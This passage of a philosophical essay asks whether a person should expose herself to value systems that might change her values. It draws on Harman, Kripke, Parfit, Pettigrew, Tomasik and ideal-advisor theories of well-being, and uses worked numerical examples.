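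Elizabeth Harman proposes a principle, Reflection for Desires, that might seem to cover such changes. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if they reasonably believe that they will later reasonably prefer it, and that they will not then be in a worse position to judge either the facts or the values. In one of her cases, somebody who dislikes authority and does not mind being lazy considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They know that the army would make them tougher and more respectful, and that they would come to value these traits and be glad they had joined. Harman does not think it follows that they should join. Ana cannot easily tell whether she meets the condition about judging values, because she would already have to know that egoists are no worse than altruists at judging what matters, which is most of what she wanted to find out.

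Ana also can't decide by asking what she would regret. According to Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Ana meets this condition whatever she does. If she reads the novel, she will be glad she did, because she will be an egoist. If she doesn't, she will still be an altruist and be glad she didn't. Cheragh, an invented writer in Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), cannot meet the condition. If she writes her book, her literary standards will rise, and she will wish she hadn't written it because it falls short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

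*The Desire Machine* considers two standards for judging a change in desires and takes each to its extreme. If we judge by the desires people had before the change, adults should have kept the desires they had at five. If we judge by the desires they have afterwards, nothing could be better for them than a machine that made them want everything that actually happens. The paper proposes asking instead whether a desire fits its object, but this brings back a standard that does not depend on what the person actually wants.

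### Refusing to look

Ana might have a more direct reason to leave the novel on the shelf, which is that she knows egoism is wrong. Saul Kripke found a paradox in reasoning of this kind, and Gilbert Harman published it in *Thought* (1973). With a factual belief it goes like this:

1. Ana knows that bed nets save lives.
2. If they do, any evidence that they don't is misleading.
3. So she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
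4. People may ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So she may ignore all evidence against bed nets, whatever it turns out to be.

Together, these steps would allow anyone who knows something to stop listening to evidence against it, even though each step looks harmless. Gilbert Harman answers that people can lose knowledge by gaining evidence. Suppose Ana reads about a careful trial in which the nets failed. Even if the result was a fluke, she may no longer know that nets save lives. If so, she also no longer knows that the trial is misleading, and she has lost her excuse for ignoring it.

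This explains why Ana cannot dismiss the trial after reading about it, but not why she should read about it at all. Kripke later pressed this point in *On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge*. Someone who knows a truth and wants to keep believing it seems to have a reason to avoid the evidence against it. Sometimes avoiding it is right. Nobody has to study every new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the chance of learning anything important is tiny. But Ana cannot assume the chance is that small for everything she feels sure of.

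If moral claims can be true, the paradox applies to them too. Ana knows that torturing people for fun is wrong, and she would gain little from reading a brilliant essay defending it. She can be much less sure that a stranger's illness matters as much as her brother's, because many decent, thoughtful people disagree.

If there are no moral truths, the second step fails for values, because there is no truth for the novel to mislead Ana about. She might still refuse to read it in order to protect what she cares about. But Gilbert Harman's answer then has no clear counterpart for values. A person who gives up a true belief because of a fluke result has at least responded well to the evidence, but if Ana stops caring about strangers, she may not have responded to evidence at all.

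### Binding a later self, or giving it a share

People who expect their values to change can also try to limit what their later selves will do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are so much a part of him that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might still feel bound by her promise, as if the older man could not release her from what she promised the younger one.

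The philosopher C. I. Lewis, whom Lenman quotes in *The Politics of the Self*, thought consistency meant not accepting now what one will later be unwilling to stand by. By that test the nobleman should give up socialism at once, which seems absurd. Yet much of the sympathy for him comes from his generous ideals. If a young nobleman instead believed that peasants exist to serve him, and tied up his estate in case he grew kinder with age, few people would want his wife to keep her promise.

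Pettigrew describes a modern version of the case. Fernando can sign up irrevocably to have a tenth of his pension go to effective charities, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew proposes that in such cases a person should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In simplified form:

V(option) = w_past · U_past + w_now · U_now + w_later · U_later

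Each U scores the option by one self's values, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Ana is certain that the novel would convert her, and that her past self gets no weight. Her present self scores not reading it at 10 and reading it at 0. If she doesn't read it, her later self will still be an altruist and will also score that choice at 10, so the average is 10 whatever the weights. If she reads it, her later self will be an egoist with a nicer flat, who scores reading it at 15. Reading then averages 15 × w_later, which is more than 10 only if her later self has more than two thirds of the weight.

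The calculation assumes that an altruist's 10 and an egoist's 15 are on the same scale, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether different selves' scores can be compared. Ana also has to guess the scores of someone she has never been, which is hard if she cannot imagine the change in advance. Parfit thought that future reasons have some authority over present choices, and complained that subjectivists could not explain why. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority. But Ana has to decide how much weight to give each self using the values she has now, and the egoist might set the weights differently. She would presumably want to give less weight to a self produced by manipulation.

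If she can, Ana might do better to make a temporary version of the nobleman's arrangement by paying next year's donation before she opens the novel. If her egoism fades within a week, no patient will have lost anything. If she is still an egoist when the next payment is due, she can decide then whether to stop, a year after reading the book.

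## Which value systems to hear, and in what order

If Ana decides to listen, she still has to choose which value systems to hear. The thought experiment has her pick them at random from a large pool, but "at random" isn't well defined until she knows what is in the pool and how likely each system is to be picked. Value systems are hard to count, and different ways of counting them would lead her to hear from different people.

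### What is in the pool

The widest pool would contain the values of every possible mind. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on moral multiplicity, Brian Tomasik asks where to stop in deciding whose reflection should count. His candidates include everyone alive today, early humans on the African savanna, whatever intelligent life would have evolved if the dinosaurs had survived, aliens, and minds that someone could build to care about sorting pebbles.

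Ana could not give every possible mind an equal chance of being drawn, because there are infinitely many. One might want pebbles in heaps of seven, another in heaps of eight, and so on. The chances must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal chances add up to zero if each is zero, and to more than 1 otherwise. She would have to give some minds a higher chance than others before the draw.

The thought experiment also needs an adherent who can explain the system and argue for it, which excludes the pebble sorter and pigs. Tomasik objects similarly to basing ethics on what people would agree on after discussion, because most animals have feelings and wants but cannot join in. Ana could hear about a pig's interests only from a human who spoke for it, as the adherent who puts suffering first might.

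A pool of every system that people have held is more manageable, although some, such as the Aztec religion, have no priests left to present them to Ana. If she keeps only systems with living adherents, she will miss any that died out for reasons unrelated to their merits. Limiting the pool further to adherents who try to persuade others would also exclude people whose values tell them to leave their neighbours alone.

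### Counting systems, adherents or persuaders

Even among living people, the odds depend on whether Ana counts adherents or active persuaders. Suppose there are only two value systems. System A has 90 million adherents, 1% of whom argue for it. System B has 10 million, 30% of whom argue for it. A then has 900,000 active persuaders and B has 3 million.

| What Ana draws | Chance of A | Chance of B |
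|---|---|---|
| A system, with each equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| An adherent | 90% | 10% |
| An active persuader | 23% | 77% |

She could still miss a system after several draws. If she draws five adherents, there is a 59% chance that all five hold A and she never hears about B. If she draws five active persuaders, there is a 27% chance that she never hears about A, even though nine people in ten hold it.

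Everyday life is closest to the bottom row, because missionaries seek out listeners much more often than contented people do. The main advantage of drawing this way is that persuaders are easy to find. Drawing by adherent makes sense if Ana wants to know what most people value, but 90 million people who learned A from their parents have not each examined it and found it correct. To find arguments she has never considered, she should draw by system, since a tenth adherent of A would mostly repeat what the first nine told her.

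Drawing by system has its own difficulty, because somebody has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. With five systems in the pool, hedonism has a 20% chance of being drawn. Suppose the hedonists notice that they disagree about whether some pleasures are of a higher kind and whether a pleasure counts if it rests on a false belief, and so divide into four schools. The pool now holds eight systems, four of them hedonist, and the chance of drawing a hedonist one has risen to 50% without anybody changing their mind.

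MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) raises the same problem for people who act on whichever moral theory they think most likely to be true. In its example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% confidence in a utilitarian theory that permits the killing and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so by this rule she should kill. Then she learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, and she has 30% confidence in each. Both permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it is now the one she thinks most likely, so she should refrain.

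Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend acting on one's favourite theory, propose counting two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a situation where they require different actions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that nobody would then have much confidence in any single theory, because almost every theory comes in versions that differ in some rare case. In Ana's pool, nearly every adherent would have a system of their own, because hardly any two people agree about every case they might face. Drawing by system would then amount to drawing by adherent.

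If we choose value systems by drawing adherents at random, splitting hedonism into more schools doesn't increase its overall chance of being heard, because the number of hedonists stays the same. But this method favours systems that are good at gaining adherents.

### Selection for spread

A value system can grow by recruiting adherents or because its adherents raise many children in it. Suppose A has 90 million adherents, 1% of whom actively persuade others, and B has 10 million, 30% of whom do. Each persuader wins one convert every ten years from people who held neither system, and converts are as likely as other adherents to become persuaders. A then grows by 1% a decade and B by 30%, so after ninety years A has about 98 million adherents and B about 106 million. B overtakes A because a larger share of its adherents persuade others, even though its persuaders are no more skilled, and the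 result would be the same whichever system was right.

Birth rates can have a similar effect without anybody persuading an outsider. Tomasik mentions religions that oppose birth control, which do very well because their members have many children. The Shakers, by contrast, were a Christian sect that required celibacy. Tomasik expects antinatalist movements, which hold that having children is wrong, to do badly for the same reason the Shakers did. Ana would probably never draw an antinatalist by counting adherents, even if the antinatalists were right.

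Tomasik contrasts this with everyday factual beliefs. People who misjudged cliffs or berries tended to die, so the surviving beliefs about such things are roughly true. Someone who is wrong about what they owe to strangers faces no comparable danger. He does think competition will favour moralities that let their holders plan strategically, and, to be charitable to moral realists, he suggests this could be one feature of objective morality. Beyond that, he doubts that selection strongly favours any particular ideology.

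Hanson thinks that selection used to do more to keep values useful. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one developed harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture. Peace and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die, while activists change norms quickly. Hanson concludes that many shared values are now drifting, meaning they change without selection to correct them.

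On his account, the main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others. He projects that small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would come to dominate the world in a few centuries if they kept doubling every twenty years. At this rate, a group of 400,000 would number about 410 million after two centuries and 13 billion after three.

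A LessWrong post, *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, asks from whose point of view this would be a problem. If the Amish replace liberal Westerners, selection is working as expected. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would be lost, just as Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to stop Christianity from replacing it. Those people have a fair reason to resist, but it rests on values they already have, and it gives Ana no reason to think that adaptive values are better. A commenter also doubts the projection because people like having children and birth rates in rich countries may recover.

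Where selection is weak, values may become common because prestigious people hold them. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson observes that communities freely copy the values of their prestigious members. During his life, religion and patriotism have declined, and people have become far more accepting of homosexuality. He complains that people now justify such changes with arguments that he and others knew long ago and rejected. But people can reject a good argument out of prejudice and accept it once the prejudice weakens, so the lack of new arguments does not show that the old values were better.

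A value system that has lasted for centuries is at least one that people can live by and pass on. That gives Ana some reason to prefer it to one that nobody has tried, but the number of people who follow it is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### The order of the visits

Once Ana has drawn her five adherents, she can hear them in 120 orders. Tomasik asks whether an ideal process of reflection would have to try every order, since what people hear first or last may influence them more, and he thinks the results would almost inevitably differ. To try them all, Ana would have to forget everything between rounds, and at three weeks a visit she would need nearly 35 years.

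Part of the problem is a bias toward views heard early. Tomasik compares early experiences to the first sled run down fresh snow, which leaves a track that later runs tend to follow. In his informal experience, it is almost impossible to change the moral views of anyone over about 25, though he notes that Peter Singer seems to have moved from one form of utilitarianism to another in his sixties. Ana can reduce some of this bias, for example by inviting the first adherent back after the last one.

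But the order could matter even to a listener with no such bias, because what she accepts from one adherent affects how persuasive she finds the next. If the hedonist comes first and convinces Ana that only feelings matter, the adherent who prioritizes suffering need only convince her that agony outweighs pleasure. If the Stoic comes first and convinces her that pain is not a real evil, the same argument about agony will have little effect, even if she considers it just as carefully.

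Carlsmith extends this worry to people who eventually learn everything, since they too might end up with different values if they learned it in different orders. In real life, the order in which people encounter things certainly affects their values. He imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves with her to Delaware for her medical residency, reads Seneca and befriends libertarians. Carlsmith claims only that such differences might remain under full information.

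Tomasik is more confident. He describes a reflective equilibrium as an absorbing state, a term from probability theory for a state that a process never leaves once it enters. He thinks there are many such states, and that people who study philosophy will end up in different ones from people who study biology or international relations.

Two people with different guesses about whether a coin is biased will come to agree if they watch enough tosses, provided neither ruled out any possibility at the start. The order of the tosses makes no difference to someone who updates by the rules of probability. Arguments about ultimate ends may not work like this. If there are moral facts, they might lead different listeners to the same answer, as the coin's actual bias does. If there are none, any agreement would have to come from what the listeners have in common.

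### Running the process many times

Tomasik considers dealing with path dependence by starting from many different minds, putting each through many procedures of reflection, and seeing which final views turn up most often. This might at least rule out some moral views as unstable.

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat where a person could try hearing ideas in different orders. A superintelligent AI adviser there can simulate copies of the person's younger self. One copy might read Derek Parfit before discovering a certain blog, and another might read him afterwards. The copies write up what they have learned, and the person can even let one of them choose the final values. Gloor admits that the adviser could not be entirely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some method.

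Tomasik's own objection to counting end states is that the count depends on where the runs begin. The share of runs that finish in end state j is

share(j) = Σ w_i · P(j | i)

where w_i is the share of runs that begin from starting point i, and P(j | i) is the chance that such a run finishes in j. Suppose Ana could simulate 1,000 versions of herself, some with strict parents and some with easygoing ones. Of those with strict parents, 75% become Stoics, 20% hedonists and 5% egoists. Of those with easygoing parents, 20% become Stoics, 75% hedonists and 5% egoists. If 900 of the 1,000 have strict parents, 695 finish as Stoics and 255 as hedonists. If 900 have easygoing parents, these two numbers change places.

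Egoism gets 50 runs either way. No choice of weights can raise its share above 5%, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number being averaged. So Ana could learn that someone like her is unlikely to end up an egoist, even if she hasn't decided how many of the copies should have strict parents.

This works only if she starts the runs from people fairly like herself. Tomasik suggests that if the runs started from arbitrary minds, about as many might end up wanting to increase suffering as wanting to reduce it. If the starting minds appeared in proportion to how often evolution produces them, he would expect most to end up wanting to reduce suffering, since many societies would have norms against causing it.

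Ana would have to limit the procedures too. Tomasik points out that for any moral view, there is a procedure that consists of adopting it. If she included enough procedures of the form "become an egoist", egoism would win.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the possibility of several end states for coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal to look for what people would agree on if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. This possibility didn't worry him as long as everyone ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But Ana would already need some values to recognize such a place.

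### A model of ten reflecting agents

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a computer model to see how often separate thinkers reach the same view. In the model, ten agents who never communicate each try to bring a general rule into line with their intuitions about particular cases.

A case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from the central case and still fall under the rule. Suppose Ana's rule says when she must help somebody, and the five features are that the person is a relative, lives nearby, is in great pain, is not to blame, and can be helped with little sacrifice. Her central case is YYYYY and her tolerance is 0.2, so the rule covers any case that differs from YYYYY in at most one feature.

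The agents take the cases one at a time. If an agent has no intuition about a case, or has one that agrees with its rule, it follows the rule. If the rule and the intuition conflict, the agent can move the centre of the rule, change the tolerance, drop the intuition, or postpone the case. An agent never reverses a classification. It reaches equilibrium when it has classified every case and its rule fits all the classifications.

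Ana's rule shows how order can matter in such a model. A stranger abroad with malaria is NNYYY, two features away from her centre, so the rule does not require her to help, but her intuition is that she must. She could move the centre to NYYYY or YNYYY, each one feature away from the stranger's case. Suppose she picks NYYYY at random. Next she considers a relative abroad, YNYYY, about whom she has no intuition. This case is two features from her new centre, so she decides that she need not help.

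If she had considered the relative first, she would have accepted that case under the original rule. She could not then have moved the centre to NYYYY for the stranger, because that would have reversed her earlier decision. She would have moved it to YNYYY and accepted both cases. A real person would presumably find it odd to help strangers abroad but not relatives there, and would go back and revise the rule, which the model does not allow.

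Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that when the agents had little in common, they finished in close to ten different equilibria on average. Even the best results for agents who started with different rules were worse than the worst results for agents who started with the same rule.

The agents did well only when they shared nearly everything, including the starting rule, the usual way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the number of cases they had intuitions about, and the order of the cases. Even then, some groups split because small random differences in how agents resolved conflicts led to more differences later. The agents split further when they saw the cases in different orders.

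More intuitions led to more disagreement, because each intuition can conflict with the rule, and each conflict forces a choice that another agent may make differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that an agent could find a case intuitively acceptable only if the case had a certain feature. This helped only when the agents had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases.

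The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people who follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly might still disagree because they start from different places. In the model, agents could disagree even when they had the same starting rule, intuitions and order of cases.

It is hard to say how far this applies to people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium, and acknowledge that this may make it harder for different agents to reach the same one. They also suspect that agents who talked to one another would agree more often, and give the example of judges, whose rulings become precedents that later judges must respect.

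Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, reports a more hopeful result from a different model, in which an agent considers all its commitments together and can revise any of them. The agent looks for the combination of commitments and theory with the highest score:

Z = 0.55 · A + 0.35 · S + 0.10 · F

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S how systematic the theory is, and F how close the commitments remain to the original ones. In one example, an agent begins with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save five. The agent ends up with the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and gives up the judgment that the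 bystander may divert the trolley.

Freivogel ran 26,000 simulations, using 13,000 sets of arguments with two random starting points each. The agents did not always reach a single answer, but reflection increased their agreement, and Freivogel concludes that the method does not let people justify just anything. This is compatible with Baumgaertner and Lassiter's findings, since two people can move closer together and still end up with different views. How much order matters seems to depend on how willing people are to reopen settled questions, so Ana should reconsider what she accepted from the first adherent after she has heard the fifth.

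### What agreement would show

If reflective people did tend to reach the same values whatever order they heard the arguments in, some philosophers would take this as a sign of moral truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* discusses an argument of this kind by Michael Smith, who held in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement over time and that this is good inductive evidence for moral realism. The paper looks for explanations of the agreement that do not need objective moral facts.

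Hanson's account of copying would be one such explanation. If elites around the world imitate one another, their values will become more alike whether or not those values are true. In *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggests that reflection may lead minds to converge through "social logic plus shared evolutionary underpinnings". Another compares this to birds, bats and insects each evolving wings. If groups that punish cheating do better than groups that don't, many societies will independently come to disapprove of cheating.

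Tomasik compares forming moral views to sexual imprinting. People from different backgrounds would not come to agree about which faces are beautiful just by discussing it longer. Some features attract nearly everyone, but nobody infers from this that they would attract every possible mind.

Agreement among humans is only modest evidence for realism, because shared psychology could produce it too. Agreement among minds with very different histories would be much stronger evidence, but Ana has no such minds to consult. For an idealizing subjectivist, it does not matter whether the agreement comes from shared psychology. On that view, an egoist could not defend egoism by pointing out that Ana rejects it on reflection only because of her evolved sympathy.

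Complete agreement may be too much to hope for. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the most likely way for humanity to reach a nearly ideal future is partial agreement combined with trade or compromise.

Ana could try a small version of Tomasik's test by asking twenty friends to hear the same five adherents, with a random order for each friend. If eighteen of them ended up rejecting egoism, she could be more confident that she hadn't rejected it just because of the order in which she heard the arguments. But their agreement would be weak evidence that egoism is false, because they grew up much as she did.

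## Understanding a value system as its adherents do

After three weeks with a Stoic, Ana and her friends would all know what Stoics believe and why, but none of them would have lived as one. If Ana then rejected Stoicism, the Stoic could answer that she doesn't know what she is turning down.

John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both would choose. Sobel describes the idea behind this test as the view that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. Many people know both opera and card games well enough to compare them, but nobody can compare a lifetime as a Stoic with a lifetime as a hedonist after living both.

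Later philosophers used an imaginary judge instead of a real one. Henry Sidgwick asked what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of how each option would turn out. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Philosophers call these full-information theories.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why full-information theories demand so much of the judge. A person may want a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the judge needs the facts, as well as the intelligence to understand them. To choose between two films, a person also has to know how each would affect them, and only someone who has seen both can know that.

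By this point the judge may want quite different things from the person. Shemmer imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, which hardly shows that theorems would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton's solution, in 1986, was to ask the informed self for advice. Let Ana+ be Ana with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and with no errors of reasoning. Then, roughly:

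x is good for Ana if and only if Ana+, thinking about Ana's situation, would want Ana to want x.

Ana+ may love expensive wine and still advise Ana, who can't taste the difference, to buy the cheap bottle.

Shemmer objects that Railton does not explain how Ana+ should decide what to advise. If she wanted leisure for herself and drudgery for Ana, we would conclude that she was cruel, and we wouldn't recommend drudgery. Railton could require her to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards Ana means wanting what is good for Ana, which is what he set out to define.

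### Why nobody may be able to know every life

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* sets out the steps of his argument.

Sobel starts from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them. If so, Ana+ cannot learn from any description what it is like to be a Stoic. She has to live as a Stoic, as an egoist, and in every other way open to Ana.

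On the serial model, Ana+ lives these lives one after another and remembers them all. The trouble is that each life changes how she experiences the next. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had a hundred kisses cannot find out what it would be like for this one to be her first. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds that if all of a person's possible lives included 1963, the news of Kennedy's assassination would shock the judge only once. If Ana+ has already spent sixty years as a Stoic, she will take a Stoic's composure into the hedonist's life and will not find out how that life feels to a hedonist who never had that composure.

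So suppose she forgets each life before she begins the next, and regains all her memories at the end. In this amnesia model she lives every life fresh, but she still has to compare them afterwards. As an egoist she thought generosity was sentimental, and as a defender of tradition she pitied people who had no one to look after. She made each judgment from within one life. Once her memories return, her standpoint belongs to none of those lives, and remembering a life from there may be very different from living it. Sobel also suspects the process would drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane would be too unlike Ana to advise her.

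Sobel has two more objections. First, Ana's informed self at twenty may disagree with her informed self at fifty, and there is no obvious way to choose between them or strike a balance. Second, Ana+ may be so used to her own powers that she regards Ana's ordinary life as we might regard our own after a severe brain injury. She may then decide that Ana would be better off dead.

The last objection is probably the weakest. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky attributes it to people's tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, with losses typically counting 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. Ana+ would see becoming Ana as an enormous loss. An adviser who ignored that loss and knew how Ana would experience each improvement would have no reason to want Ana dead.

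Yudkowsky also questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A heroin addict knows from experience how strongly heroin makes people want it, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this knowledge is a reason to give him any. The altruist who left the egoist novel on the shelf could make the same argument about egoism.

### An adviser with no point of view

Connie Rosati raised a different objection to full-information theories in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, compares a life of sympathetic attention to other people with one of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't require different tastes from eating peach, but fully appreciating the sympathetic life requires sensitivity to others, and appreciating the obtuse life requires lacking it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they might have no personality left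 with which to prefer either.

Rosati also doubts that Ana must care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a man keeps telling his friends their faults. His informed self needs empathy that he lacks to know how this feels to them, and with that empathy it will want him to stop. He may care no more about that wish than a man who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who craves it.

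Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted. Rosati herself allows that people can give the adviser authority as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made them want advice. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to another of Rosati's objections, that these theories tie people to their present motives even when they aspire to be different. He counts a person's ideals among their motives, so Ana's wish to be less anxious would already be one of the motives her adviser takes into account.

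Don Loeb's objections, also from 1995, are more practical. Learning everything relevant would take many lifetimes. Going over the same material repeatedly could make the judge bored, bitter or indifferent, which would distort the verdict. Limiting the judge to the science of Ana's day would make what is good for her depend on when she was born.

### Rougher comparisons and less information

Campbell replies that a rough comparison may be enough. In his version the judge lives each life under amnesia, as often as necessary, and compares the lives two at a time by how satisfying they felt. A life gets two points for each win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Suppose Ana+ finds life X clearly more satisfying than life Z but cannot separate life Y from either:

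X = 2 + 1 = 3

Y = 1 + 1 = 2

Z = 0 + 1 = 1

The scores rank the lives even though two of the three comparisons were too close to call. Repetition will not bore the judge, because amnesia erases the memory of each earlier visit. Campbell concedes that nobody can feel a sadist's delight and a philanthropist's delight at the same moment, but people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry without being able to fully taste both at once.

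This works because Campbell asks only how satisfying each life felt, not which life the judge would want the person to have. How satisfying a life felt is a fact about the experience, so he expects every competent judge to give roughly the same ranking. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and Campbell hopes that most people would not want that life for themselves even if they knew it was the most satisfying. So his method cannot settle Ana's dispute between the hedonist and the Stoic, because it ranks lives by how they feel, which is the hedonist's standard and one the Stoic would reject.

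*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of Ana, each developed from a different age or along a different path, and appointing some of them to a parliament that votes and bargains. Each member lives only one life, which avoids the problems with amnesia. The proposal can tolerate some error because it is a way of finding out what is good for Ana, not a definition of it. But no member can compare its own life with all the others, and if most paths lead to madness, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly mad. A commenter points out that each member might argue for whatever would make Ana more like itself, as the five people she has already met did.

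The other solution is to require less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory in which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also defends a weaker requirement. He distinguishes three kinds of preferences: those people actually have, those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and those they can form with accurate information and careful judgment. He argues that the usual criticisms cast doubt on theories based on the first two kinds but not on theories based on the third. How much a person has to know can vary with the choice.

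One method he discusses, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, counts an option as better for someone if they never choose the alternative when both are available, however the choice is presented. If their choices vary with the presentation and no clear mistake explains why, the method doesn't determine which option is better. Ana cancelled her donation during the egoist's visit but would have kept it during other visits. If the egoist only affected how the options were presented, the method can't determine from her choices whether donating is better for her. But the egoist would say that he gave her reasons, so the difference in her choices wasn't just an effect of presentation.

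On a modest standard, Ana can reasonably decline to become a Stoic without having lived as one. But she needs to know what Stoics do day to day, and she should have put her objections to somebody who could answer them.

### From her own good to what she owes others

Sobel, Rosati and Loeb were all arguing about what is good for the person choosing, and Mill deliberately left moral considerations out of his test. Ana also wants to know whether a stranger's fever should count for as much as her mother's loneliness. The arguments apply differently to that question because it isn't about which life would suit her.

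For one thing, living as an adherent matters less. People can condemn slavery without ever having owned slaves. Slave owners knew that life firsthand, but the comfort it gave them probably made them worse judges of it, and they lacked the experience of the people they owned. Similarly, Ana might learn more about the egoist's principle from a family on the malaria ward than from living by it for ten years.

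Rosati's complaint about an adviser with no point of view is also weaker for moral disputes. An adviser without a personality is badly placed to say which life suits Ana, but many people want a moral dispute judged by someone with no personal stake. The judge must still care about something, because an observer with no concerns would approve of nothing, and the hedonist and the Stoic would disagree about which concerns to give it.

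Ana can reasonably say that fine wine is no good to her because it doesn't move her. But if the egoist says that strangers' illnesses don't move him, a moral realist will answer that he ought to help them anyway. Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on the values they start with, would be less sure.

Even so, some moral claims may be hard to appreciate from outside. The defender of tradition might say that Ana will see what a family custom is worth only after keeping it for years, including years when she doesn't feel like it. He could be right, but she would also grow fond of a worthless custom if she kept it that long.

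### Lives that nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices in which people can't foresee what they would be choosing. A transformative experience teaches someone something they could not have learned without it and changes what they care about. Ammann lists becoming a parent, immersion in an unfamiliar culture and nearly dying as examples. Paul's best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. They sound sincere, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value.

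Ana is in much the same position with the Stoic, who assures her that a person who stops fearing illness sees everything differently. Paul thinks such cases are a serious problem for standard decision theory, which needs to know how much the person would value each outcome. Pettigrew and others reply that the theory can cope. Ana can treat the value of her future life as one more thing she is unsure about. If she gives a 60% chance to Stoic life being worth 12 to her and a 40% chance to its being worth 4, she gets

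EU(become a Stoic) = 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8

and she can compare that with, say, 8 for her present life. The sum is easy, but it is hard to see where she would get the 12 and the 4. She could ask a hundred former altruists how Stoicism had worked out for them. People happily choose hotels on evidence of this kind, but most would balk at deciding whether to have a child by it, and Paul thinks their inability to imagine the new life is part of the reason.

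Better information would not always help. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single, a case much like that of Pettigrew's writer Cheragh. Even with perfect foresight, this person would have no stable standard for deciding which life is better for them.

In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences. He builds on Farbod Akhlaghi's claim that people have a right to discover for themselves who they will become. Silver gives the example of Samuel, a seventeen-year-old with enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if he would be happier there, because Samuel has made himself who he is through his own choices and is entitled to affirm that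 by staying as he is. By the same reasoning, Ana could refuse if the Stoic insisted that she try ten years of Stoic life before turning it down.

Silver extends this right to cases of moral change. Meeting morality's demands may require people to become someone else, and he thinks they may wrong themselves by complying even when they ought to comply. This view seems much less attractive when applied to a slave owner who refuses to start caring about the people he owns, saying that he is affirming who he has been. Silver's right would not make his conduct acceptable. The right protects Ana against pressure, but it gives her no evidence that her present values are correct.

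### Working towards a value

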